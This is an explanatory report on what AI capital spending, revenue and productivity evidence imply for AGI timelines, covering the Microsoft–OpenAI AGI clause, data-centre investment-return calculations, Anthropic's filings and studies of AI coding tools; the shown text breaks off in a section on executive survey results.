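# What AI spending and its returns say about when general intelligence could arrive

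## What is being forecast, and why does money matter to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Some credible forecasters, including the heads of leading AI laboratories, expect it within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Some forecasters expect superhuman AI, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, soon after AGI.

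Companies are spending heavily on AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put more than $210 billion into chips, data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. AI products so far bring in much less than that. Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion left over after paying for their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

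These sums may turn out to be small if AGI is close, but much of the money may never be earned back if it is far off. Whether financial figures can help anyone judge which is true depends on what forecasters mean by AGI and on what can be inferred about it from spending and revenue.

### Definitions of AGI

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Some forecasters use a stricter standard, top-human-expert-dominating AI, which requires a system to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared AI with a well-educated adult, adapting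 psychometric tests to ten domains such as reasoning and memory. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the serious gaps.

How far the choice can move a date is easiest to see where one survey covered two targets. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence". For "full automation of labour" the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some of the difference. Wording alone accounts for some too, since they report that a change of framing within a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Their own usage wobbles here. In one place they gloss high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another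 as machines that do most human professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the human researchers then checked and revised.)

Forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capable system will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, while economists mostly forecast when such systems will measurably change output or employment. Deployment, when the capability reaches widely used products, comes between the two. A researcher who expects a capable system in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 can therefore both be right. Revenue comes with deployment, because customers pay for what they can use. A laboratory could in principle have AGI on its own machines before earning any income from it.

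### The contract that put a price on AGI

For several years, one contract tied AGI directly to money. Under the terms of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item on the exhibits in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

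In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that this threshold could be many years away, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

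Under a test like this, weak returns would show that AGI had not arrived, but only because the contract defined it that way. A narrow system that sold extremely well might come close to passing, while a system that outdid every expert would arguably fail if rivals sold the same service at cost. The test may have been a sensible way to settle what OpenAI owed its investors, but it is no use for forecasting capability.

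The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is no longer in force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows it through the companies' public statements. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they said the contractual definition was unchanged. They amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it had been removed.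 Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the expert panel is gone too and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and his Microsoft counterpart, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. Forecasters who share some of these doubts tend to use quantities they can measure.

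### The measures

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. At the end of October 2026, the four companies planned capex of between $720 billion and $740 billion for the whole year, according to Fitzgerald's tally. Capex figures cover everything a company builds, including Amazon's warehouses, but most of the third quarter's spending went to chips and server sites.

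Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing for AI and for much else, took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of $184 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year. If monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion to $2 billion over a year, the run rate at the end is $24 billion, but the company has taken in only about $18 billion. Comparing a run rate with a year's capex therefore makes revenue look too high relative to spending. For investors, the comparison that matters is the investment-return gap, the difference between what AI investment must earn to pay for itself and what it earns now.

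Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues report that it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010 for the leading models. This growth understates progress, because researchers also find algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute combines both gains in one number. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms, hypothetically, halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute grows tenfold. The gain from algorithms is harder to estimate, because companies keep many of their techniques secret.

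Neither dollars nor computation measures what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times human professionals on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the length at which the model succeeds, for example, half the time. In December 2025 it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This is how long the tasks take a skilled human, and the model may need far less time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, five hours would become roughly fifteen within a year of the estimate. The tasks come mostly from software work, so a long horizon is some way short of AGI on any of the definitions above.

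The other common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A benchmark can hardly separate a good model from a better one once both score near the maximum. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, accuracy rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to over 86 per cent for several models by 2024, close to the roughly 90 per cent that human experts reach. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so researchers can keep following a trend after scores on any one test approach the maximum.

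### Money as input and as evidence

Money affects when AGI arrives because it buys what developers need to build AI, most clearly computation. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls as a power law in the computation used to train it: L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the computation, and a and b are constants. Doubling C multiplies the error by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. If b is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling cuts the error by about 3.4 per cent, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 29 per cent. Each further cut of the same percentage therefore requires multiplying computation by the same factor, and spending must grow by that factor too unless chips get cheaper just as fast. Nobody has established how a given fall in error translates into general intelligence.

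One commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT), roughly estimated that training at a scale of five gigawatts of power would cost $50 billion a year or more. The total would be $100 billion if the company used as much computing again to serve its customers. A good part of capex pays for answering users' requests rather than training, so total capex overstates what goes into new models. Money also pays for researchers, who look for the better algorithms that count toward effective compute and use a lot of computing in their experiments.

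Spending is also evidence of what AI can do now and what people expect it to do later. A firm that renews its AI subscriptions shows something about how useful present systems are to it, while an investor who pays for a data centre that will open in two years is acting on expectations about systems that may not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues call the spending of the big technology companies an "implicit forecast", and observe that no earlier wave of AI investment was nearly as large. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, a hand-built database of common knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. They also question how reliable this forecast is, because the companies that spend most make the boldest claims about AGI, and because companies could spend as much out of fear of falling behind a rival, without believing that AGI is near.

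Investors' trades often reflect their views about earnings rather than AI capability. After the results for the third quarter of 2026, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value, according to an account relayed by Finance.ua. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 13 per cent, the most of the four big spenders. Its management had conceded that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. A shareholder could sell on that news while believing that Gemini was improving as fast as ever.

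The input and the evidence can change independently. If a blockade of Taiwan cut off the supply of advanced chips, compute would grow more slowly and AGI would probably come later, though nobody would have learned anything new about what AI can do. If firms cancelled their subscriptions because the tools disappointed them, but Google kept paying for training out of its search profits, the evidence would worsen without reducing the input. A market crash would usually affect both, so a forecaster has to work out how much each has changed. Forecasters also risk double counting in good times. A forecast that extrapolates the growth of compute already includes investors' money, so moving the date closer because investors are confident partly counts the same fact twice.

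### Three readings of the gap

People tend to explain the gap between AI spending and returns in one of three ways. The bubble explanation is that investors have overpaid for what AI will earn. The slow-adoption explanation is that the technology is useful, but returns lag because firms need years to reorganise around it. The AGI explanation is that far more capable future systems will justify the spending, which was never aimed at revenue from today's products.

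A bubble is compatible with either of the others, though public argument often treats the three as rivals. It concerns the price investors paid and who ends up with the gains. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* defines a bubble as a failure of AI companies to earn enough to justify the investment, and grants that AI might still be "completely transformational". It suggests this failure could come from competition with open models, which anyone can download and run. If these trail the best commercial models by a few months or a year, a newcomer can rent out something nearly as good for little more than the cost of the hardware, which limits what the leaders can charge. Customers would then receive most of the benefit.

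Investors can also lose money because of timing. A company that buys $100 billion of chips with a working life of five years must earn $20 billion a year after running costs to recover its outlay. If its customers are slow to reorganise and it earns only $10 billion a year, it loses half its investment, even if those customers cannot do without AI ten years later. In that case, the bubble and slow-adoption readings are both correct. If researchers used the chips to find the methods behind AGI, but a different company brought it to market in year six, the first company's investors would still lose half their money. The AGI reading would be right about the technology and about the spending helping to produce it, but wrong about those investors' returns.

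The essay nevertheless claims that if LLMs were a quick path to AGI "we'd certainly not be in a bubble", so a bubble would mean that they are not. This follows only if the builders of AGI would collect its value before their funds ran out, which the essay's own point about cheap imitation gives reason to doubt. Still, a collapse would be some evidence that investors had stopped expecting AGI soon or stopped expecting to own a share of it, since investors who expected both would be slow to sell.

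The essay also treats the lack of mass unemployment and of a surge in new products as evidence against a short path to AGI. A commenter replied that even if LLMs led to AGI in three to five years, most of those signs would appear only near the end of that period, because systems still worse than people at most things have limited economic effects. The commenter's median estimate for AGI was about ten years away, and the commenter also noted that the railways and the internet had each produced a bubble.

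## How far does AI spending exceed AI revenue?

Five American companies pay for most of the world's new AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, a database company that now also rents out computing. Their combined capex was about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 and has since grown about fivefold. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the yearly figures below from regulatory filings, company forecasts and, for Microsoft in 2026, analysts' estimates. The right-hand column shows Fitzgerald's tally of the plans the companies announced with their October 2026 results, except for Oracle, whose entry is still the earlier forecast.

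| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast by June | 2026, plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 |

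Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut is weak evidence about demand. No company has published a formal figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five companies, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four excluding Oracle.

Some of this money was not spent on AI. Amazon spent only about $51 billion of its $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The table also leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and four "neoclouds" (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), which together spent another $38 billion in 2025. Oracle's figures exclude chips that its customers supply themselves or pay for in advance.

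### What AI companies take in

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave outsiders their first full view of its finances in October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its initial public offering. A month earlier, Reuters had reported the company's 2025 accounts from a draft, in *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times as much as in 2024. Its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, so its operating loss was a little over $8 billion.

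The headline loss for 2025 was far larger, at $42 billion. Most of the difference was a non-cash charge of roughly $34 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic had raised money through convertible debt, which investors could exchange for shares. As the estimated value of the shares rose, so did the value of what Anthropic owed those investors, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the first half of 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributed most of the loss to the convertible debt. The $80.7 billion therefore does not measure the cost of running Claude.

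By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because its cash flow for the half-year was positive by $3.9 billion. Cash flow can exceed profit, for instance when customers pay in advance, and it does not yet include computing that Anthropic has promised to buy later. The September draft put cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at $518 billion, and Mowshowitz puts compute commitments in the public filing at roughly $800 billion. The higher number may reflect new contracts or a broader count. $800 billion is almost 25 years of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026.

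That pace is already out of date, because second-quarter revenue was nearly fifteen times what it was a year earlier. But Anthropic's income is less secure than its obligations, because two customers supplied almost a quarter of its 2025 revenue and many of its large clients have no long-term contract. Reuters expected the share offering to follow the November midterm elections. By late October, some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

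In September 2026, the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh used a figure of around $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. This must be close to a run rate, given how little revenue Anthropic had booked by June. The broadest estimate, from the research group Exponential View, put generative AI revenue outside China at an annualised $175 billion. InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026), an enthusiastic article for investors, reports this estimate and notes that it excludes chip sales, extra advertising income from AI, and AI features in older software.

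Generative AI's annualized revenue was somewhat less than a quarter of what five companies planned to invest in 2026. This ratio overstates the gap, because the equipment bought with one year's capital spending can generate revenue for several years.

### What one year's spending must earn

A fairer test spreads the cost over the life of the equipment. Suppose companies spend C on equipment that lasts L years, want a return of r a year on their outlay, and keep a share m of revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The yearly revenue they need is

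R = C × (1/L + r) / m.

If the $755 billion in the June forecast buys equipment that lasts six years, the equipment loses about $126 billion of value each year. A 10 per cent return for investors adds about $76 billion a year. If 60 per cent of revenue is left after running costs, covering both amounts takes roughly $335 billion of revenue a year for six years. If the equipment lasts only four years, the yearly loss of value rises to $189 billion and the revenue needed rises to about $440 billion a year.

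The formula gives too high a figure because it charges 10 per cent on the full original outlay every year, although investors get part of their money back over time. Using level payments instead, as with a mortgage, lowers the six-year figure to about $290 billion. The assumption that everything wears out in six years is also too pessimistic. Alphabet told investors that 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres with lives of seven to forty years.

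Other simplifications matter more. The $755 billion includes warehouses and offices, which AI revenue doesn't have to cover. But the calculation ignores the delay between buying a chip and switching it on, as well as the researchers' salaries and failed training runs that AI laboratories must also pay for. The 60 per cent share is also an assumption.

The sum also covers only one year's purchases, and each later year adds more. *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes the result as stacked vintages of equipment, each of which must pay for itself before it is obsolete. If the five companies kept spending $755 billion a year, after six years they would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue, six times the $335 billion needed for one year's purchases.

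The same formula gives a rough estimate of today's gap between AI investment and returns. On these assumptions, each dollar of capex needs about 44 cents of revenue a year. If the companies still spend $155 billion a year, the 2022 level, on their older businesses and everything above that on AI, then AI spending is $71 billion in 2024, $226 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026, or almost $900 billion in all. That spending needs about $400 billion of revenue a year, which is about $225 billion more than Exponential View's figure of $175 billion.

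Nearly all of that shortfall comes from spending in 2026. The extra spending of 2024 and 2025 requires only about $130 billion a year in revenue, or $155 billion with the neoclouds and xAI included, and AI revenue had passed both figures by the middle of 2026. The shortfall is large because the companies doubled their purchases before most of the new equipment could earn anything. If they had kept their spending at the 2025 level, the shortfall might be shrinking by now.

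### Cahn's two calculations

The best-known calculation of this kind, which is older and simpler, comes from *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He started from the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which he expected to reach a run rate of about $150 billion by the end of that year. Chips make up about half the cost of owning and running an AI data centre, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. The businesses that rent this computing need a margin of their own, which he set at half of their revenue, so he doubled it again to get $600 billion, the revenue AI would have to earn to cover the spending. Even with generous guesses about what the large technology companies might be earning from AI, Cahn found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

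Cahn's calculation does not account for how long the chips last. The $600 billion is what one year's chips must bring in before they wear out, or $120 billion a year if they last five years, but Cahn compared the full amount with annual revenue. This comparison works if companies buy the same quantity of chips every year, because five years' purchases would be in use at once, each needing to bring in $120 billion a year. When purchases are rising steeply, as they were in 2024, most of the earlier years' purchases are much smaller than the latest, so the method overstates what the industry needs to earn at that point. It also understates the need by assuming that data centre owners only have to recover their costs, with no return on their investment.

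A year later Cahn went further in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, concluding that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investment proposed for the coming decade. Companies were by then discussing data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. He acknowledged that AI was selling, citing run rates of over $12 billion for ChatGPT and over $5 billion for Anthropic. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to sell what already existed, while Oracle, Meta and the neocloud CoreWeave were building on a scale that only a bet on AGI could explain.

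The timing puzzled him. By his account, investors were spending more just as new models were improving less despite larger training clusters, and as well-known researchers were predicting later dates for AGI. He also suspected that the rush to spend could make AGI less likely to arrive within the next ten to twenty years, because high salaries were drawing doctoral students out of universities and a growing share of the money was going into one approach, scaling language models.

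Part of Cahn's argument quickly became outdated. The time horizons that METR measures kept lengthening after he wrote, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about sixfold in roughly a year. But his claim about returns depends on how much companies will actually build and how much the finished buildings would have to earn, not on either of these developments.

### The ten-trillion-dollar projection

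*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, estimates the cost per gigawatt of building AI data centers by pricing a representative 200-megawatt campus. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, which leaves about 167 megawatts for computing, enough for some 1,170 racks of Nvidia's current chips. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the extra power supply $0.4 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

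He then applied this cost to projects under way or planned in the United States. He estimated that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later, compared with about 57 gigawatts installed today. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts come to $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion, or about 3.6 per cent of American GDP each year. Early work on the later projects presumably accounts for most of the difference.

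The industry would need annual revenue of about $3.7 trillion by 2032 to earn the return investors expect, according to CNA's account of the paper. Starting from $100 billion, revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 per cent a year. The $3.7 trillion figure is plausible, since the formula used above gives $4.6 trillion for an outlay of $10.3 trillion if all the assets last six years. It gives about $3.9 trillion if the buildings and power infrastructure, which take a third of the money, last twenty. The growth rate is more debatable because the $100 billion covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, not the whole market. Starting from Exponential View's figure of $175 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 66 per cent a year.

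All of this depends on the pipeline of planned data centres, and developers can cancel those they have not begun. Goldman Sachs notes that market commentators have given totals from $4 trillion to $8 trillion over the next five years, and that both building costs and demand are uncertain. Estimates also differ on how spending is split between chips and buildings. In a Goldman estimate that Kshirsagar cites, the computing equipment costs three to four times as much as the data centre around it, while in Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus it costs about two and a half times as much. If chips take a larger share, more of the capital wears out quickly.

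Whether AI companies would need AGI to earn $3.7 trillion in revenue, as Cahn's argument implies, depends on how much AI adds to the economy and how much of that they can keep. Kshirsagar uses three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute for the American economy in 2030. AI adds $540 billion a year to GDP in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one. Only the extreme gain exceeds the $3.7 trillion in revenue that Van Nieuwerburgh's buildout would need in 2032. In the other two scenarios, AI companies would have to take income from somewhere else. Kshirsagar points to wages, on which American employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year, and $3.7 trillion is 23 per cent of that.

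American AI companies also sell abroad, so the target is less extreme than a comparison with American figures alone suggests. A commenter on Cahn's essay estimated the potential gain worldwide, using GDP of $110 trillion and wages of $55 trillion. A one-time productivity gain of 3 per cent and a 1 per cent saving on wages would be worth about $3.9 trillion a year (the commenter's total of $3.6 trillion is slightly too low for those inputs). The commenter took this as proof that useful agents could justify $1 trillion of annual investment without AGI. But the gain would go first to the firms that use AI, and the sellers would receive only what they could charge those firms. To collect $3.7 trillion, they would have to leave their customers almost none of the gain.

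Cahn's claim therefore looks reasonable for the full pipeline, although AI could replace a large share of paid work and still fall short of AGI on the stricter definitions. The claim does not apply to the money already spent, because revenue of $400 billion a year would cover the extra capex of 2024 to 2026, and ordinary business software and services could plausibly bring in that much.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

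The same dollar often appears in several companies' accounts. A customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays Nvidia for chips. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* treats the subscription and usage fees at the top of this chain as the actual AI revenue, on which everything below depends. In 2025 Anthropic's customers paid it $4.6 billion, while it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure. If all of that spending went to cloud companies, adding the two amounts would give almost $12 billion of apparent AI revenue, but customers supplied less than 40 per cent of it and investors covered much of the rest.

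This casts some doubt on the $175 billion, which InvestorPlace describes as real customer demand. InvestorPlace also reports that for each dollar of depreciation on AI infrastructure, cloud companies take in $1.19 and the whole generative AI economy takes in $1.32. If both ratios use the same depreciation, about nine-tenths of the total is cloud revenue. Some of that revenue comes from laboratories that pay with investors' money. But in October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said inference (running finished models for users) already brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. This is evidence of real demand, because training is the expense that laboratories are most likely to pay for with funds they have raised.

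Double counting can also inflate estimates of spending. Wachter and Wachter estimated Amazon's 2027 capex partly from contracts under which OpenAI and Anthropic will use seven gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Adding Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments to the cloud companies' capex would count many of the same machines twice. Similarly, Alphabet's $924 billion of future purchase commitments will be part of its later spending, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

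Companies also differ in how they record sales made through a partner. If a customer pays a cloud platform $100 to use a laboratory's model and the platform keeps $20, the laboratory may record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting), or $80 of revenue (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross reporting. If the laboratory reports gross and the platform also records its $20 as revenue, adding the two figures gives $120 of revenue from a $100 sale.

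Suppliers sometimes help finance their own sales. Meta announced in October 2026 that it would issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. Chips that Meta buys with this money will add computing capacity, but they are weaker evidence of demand than chips bought from earnings, because the sellers have taken on part of the risk that Meta's plans fail.

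A company that assumes a longer life for its equipment immediately lowers its yearly costs and raises its reported profits, even though no cash changes hands. Large cloud companies assume five to six years, which Kshirsagar calls questionable. If InvestorPlace's favourable ratio of $1.32 of revenue per dollar of depreciation rests on six-year lives and the equipment in fact lasts four, the $1.32 falls to 88 cents. The revenue must also pay for electricity and staff. With 60 per cent left after those costs, even the $1.32 leaves 79 cents to cover each dollar of depreciation, before any return to investors.

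Meta fits the comparison worst because it hopes to recover much of its capex through its own products, and Exponential View's estimate excludes extra advertising income. Better-targeted advertisements could therefore repay Meta's investment in data centres without the income being counted as AI revenue. Meta's management says that its Muse models are expensive to run for now, but expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

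## What have the firms that use AI gained from it?

Customers will keep paying AI companies only if the tools are worth the price. So far, researchers have found that the benefit is large in programmers' daily output, small in firms' accounts and too small to make out in national productivity figures.

### From written code to finished software

Gains from AI are easiest to look for in software, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, then compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

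The table shows the percentage increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a whole task alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

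| Increase in output, % | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

Coding activity has risen more than releases, even with autocomplete alone, where a 36 per cent rise in commits came with a 10 per cent rise in releases. The usual summary, that AI raised coding activity by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, is a little unfair because autonomous agents add to commits but cannot publish releases themselves. Without agents, commits rose by 145 per cent. The last column also adds up effects on different groups of people, since the autocomplete figures come from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025.

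Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a "weak link" model. Every stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work, such as reviewing and testing, and more of one is a poor substitute for more of the other. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, if the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor g while human effort stays the same, that stage's output grows by a factor of

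(0.75 × g^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

If twice as much work arrives at one stage, that stage's output rises by 43 per cent and the following stage's by 25 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the stage that receives it by only 59 per cent, because people would still have to deal with the code.

The model is highly stylised, as its designers acknowledge. Interactive agents did better than it predicts for files, commits and pull requests, probably because they also do some of the later work. The limit therefore moves as tools take over more stages. A system that met the stricter definitions of AGI could review and release software as well as a skilled human, so part of the loss reflects work that people still have to do with current systems.

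### One company's attempt to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits on use.

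Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase came from other changes at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

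The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Human colleagues reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while automated reviewers checked 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly fall. Nobody measured what the extra code was worth to the company's customers.

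Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If the estimate that AI raised output 1.46-fold is right, AI accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at roughly $60 each in Claude Code fees. That is probably cheap compared with a programmer's salary. But an AI company's revenue can grow far faster than its customers' output, so revenue growth is a poor measure of how much more useful the tools have become.

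Extra software is also only useful if people use it. Demirer and colleagues found that developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, with the sharpest rises on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

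### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions. The US Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

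Earlier Census figures are not comparable with these. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function", which includes simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 per cent of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old question. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to almost double within five months, but much of that jump may come from the change in wording.

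The old series also misled people in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that seemed to show adoption falling at large companies. A year later, Willison (2026) redrew the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, with the new question shown separately. Adoption had risen steadily since February 2026, to 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees.

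*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. These firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI, though this includes robotics and older kinds of machine learning. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports regular use at 89 per cent of respondents' organisations. A firm where one department uses a chatbot counts as much in these figures as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

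### What firms say they have gained

Most executives say AI has had little effect on their company as a whole. Yotzov and colleagues, with the help of three central banks, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Eighty-nine per cent said AI had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29 per cent.

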